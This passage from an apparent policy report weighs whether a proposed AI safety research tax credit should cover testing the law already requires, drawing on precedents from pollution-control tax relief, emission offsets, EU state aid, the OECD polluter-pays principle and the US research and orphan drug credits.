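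The table applies the four schemes to $10 million of equipment, again assuming a 2 percent property tax in Texas.

| Scheme | Did a law have to require the equipment? | Tax relief on $10 million | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 169, early 1970s, equipment with a 15-year life | Disputed; the EPA said no | $470,000 in present value | US Treasury |
| Small refiners' credit | Yes | Up to $2.5 million, plus a faster deduction | US Treasury |
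| Oregon's credit, older rate | No, but required equipment faced an easier test | $5 million over up to ten years | State of Oregon |
| Texas's exemption | It had to meet or exceed a rule | Up to $200,000 a year | Local governments |

### Did the relief reduce pollution?

The evidence that the laws led companies to buy equipment is stronger than the evidence that the tax relief did. In *The Clean Air Act Amendments and Firm Investment in Pollution Abatement Equipment*, Lee and Alm (2004) studied how companies responded to uncertainty about the 1990 changes to the Clean Air Act. The likelihood that Congress would pass the changes clearly affected how much companies invested in air pollution equipment, and enforcement had a weaker effect. Lee and Alm were studying regulation, so they did not measure whether section 169 increased investment further. Their results show that companies respond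 to a law before it takes effect, as some AI developers may have done with their safety frameworks.

The Congressional Research Service assessed a tax break for nuclear decommissioning, the legally required process of safely closing a nuclear plant. Utilities save for this in special funds, and the government taxes the funds' investment income at 20 percent, a lower rate than it applies to most corporate income. The lower rate cost the Treasury an estimated $500 million in 2006. According to the assessment, the tax benefit is "redundant" where regulations already ensure a clean closure, and it probably shifts part of the cost from utilities and their customers to taxpayers. Where regulations fall short, the benefit may lead to better decommissioning. By the same reasoning, a tax credit would probably be redundant for AI safety work that the law clearly specifies, but it might improve the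 work where the legal duty is vague.

The assessment also says that if utilities must pay for decommissioning anyway, a tax break on the cost has the side effect of encouraging companies to build more nuclear plants, because it makes them more profitable to own. In general, subsidizing a cost that the law requires also partly subsidizes the activity that triggers the requirement.

In 2006 companies received a credit of 51 cents for each gallon of ethanol they blended into petrol. Congress had recently required refiners to use 4 billion gallons of renewable fuel that year, rising to 7.5 billion by 2012. The Congressional Research Service concluded that with this requirement in place, the credit no longer encouraged production and instead raised the profits of ethanol producers and farmers.

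Its own figures suggest this was too strong, at least for 2006. It expected ethanol production to reach 5 billion gallons that year, a billion more than the law required, and the credit may have caused some of the extra. If every gallon earned the credit, about $2 billion went to fuel that refiners had to use anyway and about $500 million to the rest. A credit limited to the extra billion gallons could have provided the same incentive for a fifth of the money, if officials could have determined whose gallons were extra.

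Tax relief can also increase pollution if it makes production cheaper. In *Environmental Consequences of Investment Stimulus Policy*, Andersen, Curtis and Ohrn (2025) compared sites that benefited to different degrees from bonus depreciation, which lets American companies write off many kinds of new equipment faster. They found that it raised annual emissions by 30 percent, causing an estimated $20 billion to $45 billion of environmental damage a year. This does not mean that section 169 increased pollution, because its relief was only for pollution-control equipment. The current text (U.S. Code, *Internal Revenue Code § 169*) excludes equipment that significantly increases a plant's output or capacity, or reduces its operating costs.

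Some evidence supports the critics' fear that companies would choose expensive equipment over cheaper methods, though tax relief may not have been the reason. In 1990 Congress created a market in permits for sulphur dioxide, which let power plants choose how to cut their emissions. Legal Planet's *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* (2022) reports that the market saved less money than expected, partly because some plants installed scrubbers when burning low-sulphur coal would have been cheaper. In states that regulate electricity prices, a utility's shareholders can earn a return on its investment in equipment, which may explain the choice. Section 169 gave companies a small additional reason to prefer equipment.

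These schemes seem to have done more to share the cost of pollution control than to increase the amount of it. The case that a scheme led to additional pollution control is strongest for Oregon's 50 percent credit, which was large enough to influence companies' decisions and also covered voluntary projects.

### What carries over to AI?

An official can check that a plant bought a scrubber and what it cost, and a monitor in the chimney can measure how much pollution still escapes. Diesel is even easier to check, because a laboratory can measure its sulphur content. An AI risk assessment consists mostly of staff time and computing. An official can check that a developer wrote one and paid the people involved, but judging whether its conclusions are sound takes expertise and access to internal evidence, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports did.

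The best feature of the refiners' credit was paying for each gallon of clean fuel. Congress also pays for captured carbon by the ton. This would be hard to copy for AI safety, which has no agreed unit, so an AI credit would have to pay for spending, as section 169 did. The Environmental Law Reporter warned that a company could claim every available write-off for equipment and still barely reduce its pollution. A developer could similarly claim the credit for months of testing that found nothing because the tests were poor.

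Certification would carry over more easily to AI safety work. Environmental agencies, which understood the equipment, decided what qualified for the pollution schemes, so tax officials did not have to assess it themselves. A technical agency could do the same here, though it would have to certify the quality of a method or a team as well as confirm that a report exists.

AI safety work would be harder to separate from ordinary business than scrubbers were. A scrubber usually earns its owner nothing, so section 169 could exclude profitable equipment and still cover most of what companies needed. Much AI safety work also helps sell the product. Protecting model weights guards against misuse, but it also keeps a valuable asset away from competitors. A test for dangerous behaviour may uncover faults that customers would have complained about. A credit that excluded all work with a commercial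 benefit would miss a lot of useful safety work, but without any such limit it would pay for ordinary product development. Texas's method of dividing the cost is a possible compromise, but it is harder to apply to an engineer's time than to a factory.

The bias towards equipment has a parallel in AI safety. A developer can deal with a dangerous ability by testing for it and adding safeguards, or it can avoid the danger, perhaps by leaving some material out of the training data or by not releasing a model. A credit based on spending rewards the more expensive approach more. A developer that cancels a risky release has no expense to claim for that decision, much like the power plant that switched to cleaner coal.

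The hardship argument is weaker for AI. Section 169 helped owners of plants built before the rules changed, while frontier developers keep training new models already knowing the rules. Their nearest equivalent to an old plant is a model they released before the EU's duties began and must now bring into compliance. The hardship argument might support relief for that work, but not for testing new models.

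The argument for helping small refiners does not apply to frontier developers either, because Congress excluded large refiners and California's heaviest duties fall only on large companies. The closest match to a small refiner is a small European provider of high-risk software. Texas's fairness argument is also weak here, because spending on testing goes mostly to wages and computing, which a property tax does not cover.

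The nuclear example suggests that paying for compulsory tests could encourage developers to release more models. If the tests for a new model cost $10 million, a 20 percent credit would make each release $2 million cheaper. For a company that spends $2 billion on a model, that is 0.1 percent of the investment and unlikely to affect the decision to release it. The credit could matter more to a developer that releases many cheaper versions, each of which needs its own tests.

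## Why do emission-offset and state aid rules refuse to pay for what the law requires?

While American legislatures were giving companies tax relief for required pollution equipment, other environmental rules adopted the regulatory surplus test, under which a company earns credit only for what exceeds its existing legal duties. The Clean Air Act applies the test to emission offsets, California to carbon offsets, the EPA to projects in legal settlements, and the EU to environmental subsidies.

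### Offsets for new sources of pollution

In parts of the United States where the air is dirtier than federal standards allow, a company that wants to build a large new source of pollution must first secure emission reductions elsewhere, called offsets. EPA (2023) dates this requirement to the 1970s and describes offsets as reductions beyond what law and regulation otherwise require.

Congress added the current wording of the offset rule, section 173(c) of the Clean Air Act, in 1990. The section, found in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires a new source's emissions to be offset by reductions that are at least as large and normally come from the same area. The reductions must be enforceable and in effect by the time the source opens. Reductions that the act already requires do not count.

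Suppose an old factory emits 300 tons of a pollutant a year, and the act requires it to get down to 240. A new plant nearby will emit 60 tons. If the new plant could use the factory's required cut as its offset, the two would emit 300 tons together, and local residents would lose the improvement that the cut was meant to bring. Under section 173(c), the new plant must find another 60 tons of cuts, perhaps by paying the factory to go down to 180. Total emissions are then 240 tons, the same as if nobody had built the plant.

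The Clean Air Act expressly gives credit for "incidental" reductions that it does not require, regardless of why emissions fell. If the factory switches fuel to save money and its emissions happen to drop to 180 tons, the new plant can use the drop as its offset, provided that the drop becomes enforceable. This reduction passes the surplus test but has no additionality, because the factory would have switched anyway. Total emissions are therefore 240 tons instead of the 180 they would have been without the new plant.

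Under California's climate law, *Cal Health & Saf Code § 38562*, reductions in the state's carbon market must be additional to whatever the law requires and to any reduction "that otherwise would occur". For example, a company under the state's emissions cap can cover part of its emissions with offsets from a dairy farm that captures methane from manure. The farm's project doesn't qualify if a regulation already requires the equipment, or if the farmer was going to install it anyway to sell the gas. The second test may be hard to apply in practice, because a farmer's plans are much harder to check than a regulation.

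### Projects in legal settlements

A company that breaks environmental law can sometimes reduce its fine by agreeing to carry out a supplemental environmental project, such as restoring a wetland or testing local children for lead. Giles (2015), in *Issuance of the 2015 Update to the 1998 U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, set out the EPA's conditions, mainly that the company must not be "otherwise legally required to perform" the project. If the EPA took $400,000 off a fine in return for a filter that the company already had to install, the public would gain nothing from the reduction.

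The policy defines "required" broadly. It excludes anything that federal, state or local law requires and anything a court would probably order the company to do. A company also gets no credit for a project it had already promised or started, and generally none for standard industry practice, even if no law requires it. The EPA wanted projects that would not have happened "but for" the settlement, so its policy is closer to a test of additionality than the Clean Air Act is.

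The EPA, for example, generally gave credit for compliance audits only to small businesses, small communities, and state and local governments, because most large companies already audit themselves. The credit covered the audit but not the cost of fixing the violations it found, because the law already required those fixes. The same policy would give a large AI developer no credit for the audit that Illinois requires. It would probably also have denied credit for much of the testing that leading developers did before SB 53, because that testing was standard practice.

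The EPA also distrusted profitable projects, since a company might have chosen them for business reasons. It refused credit for any project that would become profitable within five years, or three years for a small business. It accepted later profits only if the project had special merit, such as a new technology that other companies could copy.

A settlement also had to define the project. A promise to spend $1 million on something the company would choose later was not enough. Tax credits, by contrast, usually pay for spending without specifying what it must achieve.

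The federal government has stopped using these projects, though not because of the surplus test. The Justice Department withdrew its guidance on them in February 2025, objecting to payments to groups that were neither victims nor parties to the case, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *DOJ Prohibited Supplemental Environmental Projects (SEPs)* (2025). That December, Pritzlaff's *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (2025) told EPA staff to leave them out of all settlements until the agency issued new guidance. The first Trump administration had also restricted them, and the Biden administration brought them back in 2022, according to Crowell & Moring's *Is There a Role Anymore for Supplemental Environmental Projects in Environmental Enforcement*.

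### European state aid

State aid is government support that favours particular companies. EU law restricts it because a subsidy in one country can hurt competitors in another, so governments often need the European Commission's approval. The guidelines that the Commission adopted in 2022 for environmental and energy aid do not govern aid for AI safety, but they contain the most fully developed version of the surplus test.

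Under the guidelines, aid must have an incentive effect, meaning that it must change what the company does or how it does it. Aid that only covers the cost of meeting an EU standard in force has, in principle, no such effect, because the company has to meet the standard anyway. This rule turns the additionality argument into a legal presumption, so officials do not have to investigate whether a particular company would have obeyed the law.

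A company must normally apply for aid before it starts work. It can skip the application for an automatic tax break, but only if the tax break was already in force when the work began. The backdated American relief for small refiners would have failed this condition for equipment they had already begun installing.

A government can generally pay a company to meet an adopted EU standard early if the company does so at least 18 months before the standard takes effect. For a standard that takes effect on 1 January 2030, the company must finish by 1 July 2028. The public then gets at least 18 months of cleaner air that the law did not guarantee. Other schemes set different minimums. The EPA's settlement policy required two years, while the European Union's *Investment aid for early adaptation to future Union standards*, part of a 2014 regulation that exempts some aid from prior approval, required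 only one.

The guidelines also limit the amount of aid, usually to the net extra cost of the cleaner project. To calculate it, officials compare the project with a counterfactual, which is what the company would credibly have done without aid. They take the net present value of each, meaning the value today of all its future revenues minus all its costs. The most a government can pay is the difference:

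*maximum aid* = *net present value of the counterfactual* − *net present value of the cleaner project*

Suppose a manufacturer needs a new furnace. An ordinary one that meets every EU standard costs €10 million and has a net present value of €3 million. A cleaner one costs €15 million but saves fuel, and has a net present value of €1 million. The company needs €2 million to be as well off with the cleaner furnace, so €2 million is the limit on state aid. A tax credit for 20 percent of the cleaner furnace's price would pay €3 million, €1 million more than necessary.

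By the same method, if a company buys a €10 million filter 18 months before the legal deadline instead of on it, this adds about €0.7 million to its costs at 5 percent interest, plus the cost of running the filter for those months. A subsidy based on the full €10 million would mostly pay for a filter the company had to buy anyway.

The calculation depends on what the company would have done without the aid, which the company knows much better than officials do. The guidelines therefore recommend evidence from the time of the decision, such as board papers and internal business plans. Governments can avoid the calculation by asking companies to bid for aid, since a company that asks for more than it needs may lose to a rival that asks for less. Bids are easy to compare when every company offers tons of avoided pollution, but AI safety has no common unit like this.

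The EU makes one exception for work the law requires. If a country sets a stricter standard than the EU's, its companies can still receive aid to meet the national standard. Without this exception, a government that tightened its rules would lose the power to subsidise the improvement, and the Commission did not want to discourage governments from tightening them. By analogy, a federal safety research credit might still cover work that only a state law such as SB 53 requires. But a European government that uses the exception generally pays for its own stricter rule, whereas under the American proposals the federal Treasury would pay for rules that California wrote.

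### Should those who create a risk pay to control it?

The EU guidelines also rule out aid where the company could be held liable for the pollution. This rule reflects the polluter-pays principle, which the OECD adopted in 1972. According to the original recommendation, reprinted in the OECD's *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002), polluters should bear the cost of the control measures that public authorities decide on, and the prices of their products should reflect that cost.

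The principle began mainly as a rule against subsidies, meant largely to protect trade. If France paid for its steelmakers' filters and Germany did not, French steel would have an unearned advantage. A second recommendation, in 1974, clarified that the rule covered tax advantages as well as grants.

OECD members allowed some exceptions. Governments could help industries or plants that would otherwise face severe difficulties if the aid was limited to a period fixed in advance and did not significantly distort trade. The conditions were stricter for new plants than for existing ones. Aid for experiments with new pollution-control technology was "not necessarily incompatible" with the principle.

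The American tax credit for small refiners fits these exceptions better than section 169, the fast write-off for pollution equipment. The credit went to companies that might otherwise have closed, whereas Congress made section 169 permanent just two years after OECD members had agreed that such aid should be temporary.

A third recommendation, from 1989, is closer to AI safety because it deals with accidents. Under it, the operator of a hazardous installation, such as a chemical works, should pay for the reasonable precautions that the authorities require before an accident happens. The OECD explains that accident prevention works better if public funds pay for neither the risk nor its consequences. A frontier developer is in a similar position because it decides whether to build and release a model. If taxpayers pay for a fifth of the required tests, the people exposed to the risk help pay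 to control it.

The fairness argument against crediting routine mandated work is strong but has limits. The OECD cautions that the polluter-pays principle is not rigid, and that the most efficient solution is sometimes for the victim of pollution to pay the polluter. If a few million dollars of government money would prevent a catastrophe, it would be perverse to withhold it because the developer should have paid. The fairness argument is most persuasive when the developer would have done the work anyway, but in that case the lack of additionality is already a reason to refuse the credit.

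The principle and the surplus test can also give different results. A developer might invent a better way of detecting deception to meet the EU's "state of the art" duty. The surplus test could exclude the cost because the law required the work, but the OECD's exception for new technology could allow it, especially if rival developers could use the method too.

Making developers fund the credit as a group could also answer the fairness objection. In 1991 the OECD accepted that financial assistance could be compatible with the polluter-pays principle under a well-designed charging system, in which the government charges polluters and redistributes the money for pollution control. A levy on large developers could fund a safety research credit in the same way. Taxpayers would no longer bear the cost, but a credit for mandated tests would still pay developers for work the law required them to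 do.

### Is a tax credit like an offset?

The four rules guard against different kinds of damage, as the table shows.

| Rule | What the company receives | Whose requirements count | What a false credit causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act offsets | Permission to open a new source of pollution | The Clean Air Act's | More air pollution |
| California's carbon offsets | Permission to emit under the state's cap | Any law or regulation | More greenhouse gas |
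| EPA settlement projects | A smaller fine | Federal, state and local law, and probable court orders | Weaker deterrence |
| EU environmental aid | Money | EU standards in force | Wasted public money and unfair competition |
| Safety research credit | A smaller tax bill | Congress would have to decide | Wasted public money and possibly unfair competition |

An offset permits someone else to pollute, so every ton credited without an additional reduction adds a ton of pollution. A wasted tax credit costs money but does not permit anyone to take a risk. The developer might spend the money on a larger model, but it might have built that model anyway.

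The difference is clearest when most of the credited work is not additional. In the earlier example of a credit for voluntary work, only one dollar in six of the credited spending was new, but the public still got $12 million of extra safety work for $14.4 million. Now suppose a new plant emits 60 tons and offsets all of them, but only one ton in six of the offsets is additional. The offsets cause a real reduction of 10 tons, so total pollution rises by 50 tons. The tax credit is expensive but still adds safety work, while the offset programme allows the rise in pollution it was meant to prevent.

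Offset regulators therefore have good reason to reject doubtful claims, even if they turn away some genuine ones. A tax authority can be less strict. At a 20 percent rate, if at least a sixth of the spending in a doubtful category would not have happened otherwise, adding that category to the credit costs no more than $1.20 per extra dollar of safety work, the figure in the earlier example. Careful testing under a vague duty might meet that standard, but an incident report with a fixed deadline almost certainly would not.

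The state aid rules are the better precedent for a tax credit because the concern in both cases is wasted public money. Like the offset rules, they exclude work required by duties already in force, so the case for excluding clearly mandated work from the credit does not depend on the offset analogy.

### Disputes over what the law requires

The surplus test depends on knowing what the law already requires, which has not always been clear to environmental regulators. A California sewer agency, SAM, wanted credit in a settlement for enlarging an underground storage tank from 200,000 to 400,000 gallons to reduce sewage overflows in wet weather. In a letter included in *Comment Letters*, published by the state's water boards, an objector argued that the project could not count because SAM's permit allowed no overflows, so anything that reduced them was necessary for compliance and therefore required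 by law.

The objector had a point, but the argument is too broad. If the law requires a result, then every project that helps to achieve it is arguably mandatory, however ambitious or expensive. SAM could have replied that the permit did not require a tank of any particular size, but on that reading almost nothing would count as required, so it does not give a satisfactory rule either.

Whether the law requires something can also depend on who is enforcing it. Pritzlaff's memo told EPA staff to find a violation only where it was "clear and unambiguous". It also withdrew earlier guidance encouraging them to seek remedies such as outside audits and advanced monitoring. When enforcers read the law more narrowly, they require less, so more of what companies do counts as surplus even though the statute has not changed.

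A factory that cuts its emissions voluntarily can save the credit and sell it years later, when the law may already require some or all of that cut. If it cut 100 tons in 1988 and a later rule would have required 40 of them, only 60 still exceed the legal requirement when the buyer uses the credit. EPA guidance from 1994 covered this adjustment for credits from before 1990. A tax credit largely avoids the problem if the company claims it for the year in which it did the work.

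AI laws would produce more disputes like the one over SAM's tank than simple cases like the factory with a 240-ton limit. A developer with a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks could argue that the law required only its basic tests, while a tax inspector could argue that it required all of them. The developer's statements to different agencies could also conflict. To claim the credit, it would tell the IRS that its extra tests went beyond the law, but it might need to present the same tests to Europe's AI Office as part of an adequate evaluation.

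## How do existing research credits treat testing that the law requires?

The general American research credit has no regulatory surplus test, so a company can claim it for research the law required on the same terms as for research it chose to do. Australia's research incentive excludes activities associated with complying with the law. The American credit for rare-disease drugs, which Eyal-Cohen and Arbel take as their model, pays almost entirely for testing that a company must do before it can sell a drug.

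### The general American credit

Section 41 of the U.S. tax code, *Credit for increasing research activities*, does not list legally required research among the eight kinds of work that cannot earn the general credit. Those eight are research after commercial production begins, adapting a product for one customer, copying an existing product, surveys and routine testing, some software for a company's internal use, research abroad, social science, and research that someone else funds.

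The rule on funded research stops the Treasury from subsidising work that somebody else has already paid for, but Congress added no similar rule for work the company had to do anyway.

The Treasury's regulation, the eCFR's *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, includes an example of legally required work that qualifies. A carmaker redesigns a car "in response to government-mandated fuel economy requirements". Lowering the hood would save fuel but disturb the airflow that cools the engine, so the engineers design and test several alternatives. This experimentation makes up 85 percent of the redesign work. Because that is above the regulation's 80 percent threshold, the other 15 percent can qualify too. If a safety research credit copied the threshold, a developer that spent $8.5 million on experiments with a new safeguard and $1.5 million on related work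 could claim the credit on all $10 million.

An AI developer could be in the carmaker's position if it promised in its framework that a new model would not help anyone build a biological weapon. If it tried several ways of training the model to refuse such requests and compared the results, the legal duty would not stop it from claiming the general credit for that work. Running the same standard test before every release looks more like routine quality control, which earns no credit whether or not a law requires it.

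Compliance software must pass a stricter test. The regulation counts "government compliance services" as an administrative function, so a company that writes software for these services must show that the software is innovative, that developing it involved significant economic risk, and that the company could not have bought an equivalent. A system for filing incident reports under SB 53 would probably have to pass this test. But the test also applies to payroll software, so it is not aimed at legally required work.

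### Drug trials before and after approval

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, based mostly on trials in people. Phase 1 trials check safety in a small group, phase 2 trials test for the right dose and signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials check whether the results hold in hundreds or thousands of patients.

Drug companies routinely claim the research credit for legally required clinical trials. The IRS's *Pharmaceutical Industry Research Credit Audit Guidelines* (2004) told examiners that there was generally no dispute over whether developing a new branded drug involved qualified research, only over which expenses counted. In *Guidance for Computing and Substantiating the Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2012), Maloy, then head of the IRS division for large businesses, told examiners not to challenge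 qualifying costs from the discovery and trial stages if the company certified them under penalty of perjury. The IRS's *Pharmaceutical Industry Research Credit Audit Technique Guide* (2024) rates phase 1 and 2 trials as likely to qualify and phase 3 trials as likely to qualify in part. These documents are not binding law, but they show how the IRS has treated the claims.

The FDA can also order studies after it approves a drug, for example to look for rare side effects. These "phase 4" studies usually don't qualify for the credit, mainly because section 41 excludes research after commercial production begins. In 2004 the IRS rated them unlikely to qualify, even though the FDA had required some of them. It added that examiners should consider whether a study met the definition of research, not whether it came before or after approval.

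There are two exceptions. The first is that a company can claim for a trial of an approved drug if the trial is meant to establish a new use, dose or form and the FDA must approve the change, so the legal requirement helps the company qualify. The second is accelerated approval, in which the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before phase 3 is complete, on condition that the company runs further trials. Maloy told examiners to accept certified claims for those trials too, so companies could claim for studies that the FDA had ordered on drugs already on sale.

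The FDA can require the work in every row of this table, but the tax treatment varies.

| Work | Why the company must do it | Can it earn the general credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 and 2 trials | To get approval | Probably |
| Phase 3 trials | To get approval | Probably in part |
| Trials after accelerated approval | To keep approval | Yes, under the 2012 guidance, if the company certifies the claim |
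| Trials of a new use for an approved drug | To get approval for the new use | Yes, if the work is otherwise research |
| Safety studies of an existing use | The FDA sometimes orders them after approval | Probably not |
| Compiling applications and reporting side effects | The FDA requires the information | Probably not |

The IRS does not allow the credit for the paperwork because compiling data is not an experiment. By the same reasoning, an AI developer probably could not claim the credit for writing its framework or reporting incidents. Monitoring a released model often would not qualify either, because it happens after commercial production begins. It is harder to tell when commercial production begins for a model that its developer keeps updating than for a drug.

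### The orphan drug credit

An orphan drug treats a disease so rare that companies may see little profit in treating it. In 1983, Congress created a special credit for testing such drugs. The U.S. Code's *Clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases or conditions*, section 45C, set the credit at 50 percent of testing costs until Congress cut it to 25 percent for tax years beginning after 2017.

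The orphan drug credit covers only tests in people. They must take place after the FDA designates the drug as an orphan drug and before it approves the drug, so studies that the FDA orders after approval do not qualify. Tests abroad count only if there are too few patients in the United States. When a company hires a contractor to run a trial, all of the payment counts, compared with 65 percent under the general research credit.

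Unlike the general credit, the orphan drug credit has no base amount, so it applies from the first dollar of testing. On a $40 million trial, it was worth $20 million before the cut and is worth $10 million now. The general credit on the same spending is worth at most $4 million under its regular version. Under the simpler version, it is worth $2.8 million to a company that spends $40 million every year.

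Some trials qualify for both credits. United Therapeutics, a drug company, claimed both from 2011 to 2014, and the U.S. Tax Court (2023) noted that some of its expenses qualified for either. The IRS tells examiners to check that companies do not count the same expense twice. A safety research credit would need the same check because the general credit may already cover some required AI testing.

The orphan drug credit originally had a condition close to a test of additionality. A disease counted as rare only if a company could not reasonably expect American sales to recover the cost of developing a drug for it. Companies usually won't develop a drug they expect to lose money on without help.

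In 1986 Congress added a simpler rule, backdated to the credit's first year. A disease now qualifies automatically if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, and the original condition applies only to more common diseases. Officials can estimate the number of patients more easily than future sales. But a drug for 150,000 people can be very profitable, so under this rule the credit also subsidises trials that companies would have run anyway.

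Arbel calls the orphan drug programme a success because the FDA approved hundreds of orphan drugs in the decades after 1983. Those approvals are weak evidence that the credit worked. The act that created the credit also gave companies seven years of exclusive rights to sell an approved orphan drug, which may have mattered more, and advances in biology would have produced some of the drugs without either incentive. The number of approvals also doesn't show how many trials happened because of the credit and how many companies had already planned.

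Changes in the credit would provide a better test. According to an archived FDA page, Congress let the credit lapse from January 1995 to June 1996 and made it permanent in 1997. Congress halved the rate in 2018. If the credit had a large effect, the number of new rare-disease trials should have fallen after the 2018 cut relative to trials for other diseases. The 1995 lapse is harder to interpret because companies may have expected Congress to restore the credit before their trials ended.

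The credit is more expensive per extra dollar of testing when it causes a smaller share of the trials. If *c* is the credit rate and *f* is the fraction of credited testing that would not have happened without the credit, each extra dollar of testing costs the Treasury *c*/*f*. At the current 25 percent rate, that cost is $1 if a quarter of the testing is additional and $2.50 if only a tenth is. At the old 50 percent rate, half of the testing had to be additional for the cost to be $1.

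### Could the company avoid the test?

The law requires drug trials only if a company seeks approval for a drug, and no law requires it to seek approval. A subsidy can therefore still lead to trials that would not otherwise happen.

Suppose a company expects a rare-disease drug to earn $90 million before subtracting the $100 million cost of its trials. It would lose $10 million, so it drops the drug. A 25 percent credit would cut the cost of the trials to $75 million, so the company would expect a $15 million profit and go ahead. The public would get $100 million of testing and possibly a new treatment for $25 million in lost tax. If the company had expected to earn $150 million, it would have run the trials anyway, and the $25 million would have gone to its shareholders without adding any testing.

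The trial requirement is a conditional duty, which applies only if a company chooses to do something. An unconditional duty applies whatever the company chooses next. The earlier argument that paying for mandated work buys nothing is strongest for unconditional duties, because a subsidy cannot change how often they arise.

The duties in SB 53 and the EU AI Act are formally conditional, since nobody has to train a frontier model or sell one in Europe. But several of SB 53's duties continue for a company that already has a large model and enough revenue, even if it never builds another model. It must maintain and follow its framework, report incidents and send the state its summaries of risks from internal use. A credit for that work would mostly reward the company for a decision it made years ago.

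Other duties arise with each new model, such as SB 53's published risk assessments and much of the testing in Europe's Code of Practice. A credit for this work, like the credit for drug testing, makes the next product cheaper to develop. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the public wants more of the product. Congress wanted more drugs for rare diseases because patients had few treatments. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel want developers to put more of their effort into safety, which another frontier model would not by itself achieve.

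A credit for required testing would do little to increase the number of American frontier models, because the testing is such a small part of a model's cost. Some people want more of these models, perhaps to compete with China or to weaken the largest companies, but that is an argument for subsidising AI development itself.

The argument from conditional duties is stronger for small providers under Europe's high-risk rules. A start-up that could not otherwise afford to test a medical AI tool is much like a company that drops a rare-disease drug. Governments may well want more such products if the tests are good.

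The orphan drug credit differs from a credit for mandated AI tests in another way. Arbel argues that the orphan drug credit solved an "allocation problem" by changing where companies spent their next dollar. It could do so because a company choosing between a rare-disease drug and another heart drug has to run trials for either one, but only the rare-disease trials earn the orphan drug credit.

A credit for all mandated AI tests would not influence a developer's choice between two models in this way, because it would cover both models' tests at the same rate. To copy the orphan drug credit more closely, Congress would have to favour a particular kind of model, such as one designed so that outsiders can inspect how it reaches its answers. The credit could then change what developers build, even if it covered tests of those models that the law requires.

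Drug trials also lead to a decision by a regulator, so an additional subsidised drug reaches patients only if the FDA finds the evidence convincing. According to the IRS guide, only about a third of drugs go on from phase 2 to phase 3, and between a quarter and a third of those that reach phase 3 are approved. SB 53 and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do not require an agency to approve a frontier model before its release. A credit that encouraged another release would therefore pay for tests whose results the developer mostly judges for itself.

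### Australia's exclusion

Australia gives companies a tax offset for research and development, which works much like a credit. To qualify, a company must carry out "core" activities, which are experiments whose outcomes nobody can know in advance. The act that introduced the current rules (Federal Register of Legislation, 2011) excludes "activities associated with complying with statutory requirements or standards" from core activities.

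Section 355-25 of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1997, available from the legal database AustLII, gives three examples of excluded work: maintaining national standards, calibrating secondary standards, and routine testing and analysis of materials, products and other things. Under section 355-30, excluded work can still earn the offset as a supporting activity if its dominant purpose is to support core research.

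The exclusion's scope is unclear. The phrase "associated with" is broad, and the three examples are not a complete list. On a broad reading, a company could not claim as core research any experiment it ran because of a legal duty. But the examples are all routine technical work, which suggests a narrower reading that would still let a company claim for inventing a new way to meet a legal standard.

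Suppose an Australian AI developer were legally required to test its models for deception, and it spent $3 million inventing a better test and $1 million a year running it. The broad reading would exclude both costs from core research, while the narrow one would exclude only the cost of running the test, much as the American exclusion for routine testing would.

Two tribunal cases on section 355-25 leave the question open. *AAT Decision*, a government summary of a case about the mining company Havilah Resources, reports that the company's activities did not meet the definition of core research and also fell within an exclusion. The case concerned mining, so it offers little guidance on product safety tests. The tax adviser Swanson Reed describes a 2016 case about clinical trials that a company ran under contract for a foreign affiliate. Although drug trials are closely tied to legal requirements,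 the issue was whether the company ran them to generate new knowledge. This slightly favors the narrow reading.

### An American definition of legally mandated research

American tax rules once defined legally mandated research, but for the foreign tax credit rather than the research credit. The foreign tax credit lets a company subtract tax it pays abroad from its American tax, up to a limit based on its foreign income. Assigning research costs to that income reduces it, which lowers the limit. At today's 21 percent tax rate, a company with $100 million of foreign income has a limit of $21 million. If it must assign $20 million of drug trial costs to that income, the limit falls to $16.8 million.

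Drug companies therefore had a reason to assign as much research as possible to their American income. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) let them do so for research they undertook "solely to meet legal requirements imposed by a political entity". The research had to be for a specific product or process, and the companies had to expect almost no income from the results outside a single geographic source.

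The IRS applied the definition strictly. In an example from the IRS's *Legally Mandated R&E Expenses* (2003), a company runs trials in the United States to win FDA approval and then uses the same results to win approval in two other countries. The trials do not count as legally mandated, because the company used them to satisfy three governments and expected income from all three countries. They would have counted if the company had run them only to sell the drug in the United States. To apply the rule, the IRS might have to examine research budgets, sales forecasts and correspondence with the FDA for hundreds of projects. The current regulation, the eCFR's *Allocation and apportionment of research and experimental expenditures*, no longer includes the category.

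The old definition would work badly as an exclusion from a safety research credit. Frontier developers sell their models around the world, and one test for dangerous cyber abilities might satisfy California, New York and the EU at once. Such a test, like the trials for three countries, would not count as legally mandated, so its full cost could earn the credit. Unlike the drug companies, which wanted their research to meet the definition, AI developers would want their tests to fall outside it. Because of the word "solely", a developer would only have to show that it also ran the test to improve its product.

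## How would the choice affect companies' promises and future laws?

Whether the credit covers legally required work can affect what companies promise and which laws they support. If it excludes such work, a developer has a reason to keep its extra testing out of any legally binding document. Covering the work may make strict requirements easier to pass, but each new requirement then costs the Treasury money.

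### Would developers promise less?

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, including any tests the framework promises. Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on tests that no law requires. Under a 20 percent credit that excludes mandated work, it can claim $2 million. If it promises the same tests in its framework, California law requires them and the developer loses the credit.

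| Where the developer promises the tests | Yearly credit if the rules exclude mandated work | Yearly credit if the rules include it | Maximum SB 53 fine for skipping the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its framework | None | $2 million | $1 million per violation |
| In a separate voluntary policy | $2 million | $2 million | None, unless it misleads the public about them |

The fine already discourages ambitious promises, but mainly from developers that might break them. The exclusion would also discourage a developer that intends to run the tests, because just putting the promise in its framework would cost the developer $2 million a year.

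The developer could get the credit back by deleting the promise from its framework, and it could still keep testing. But if it later dropped the tests to save time, the attorney general could not fine it for breaking its framework. The public might also learn less, because the summaries California requires with each new model cover only assessments that the developer conducted under its framework. Safety staff who reported the missing tests could lose some protection too. The act protects reports of violations and of specific and substantial dangers to the public, and skipping an unpromised test is not a violation.

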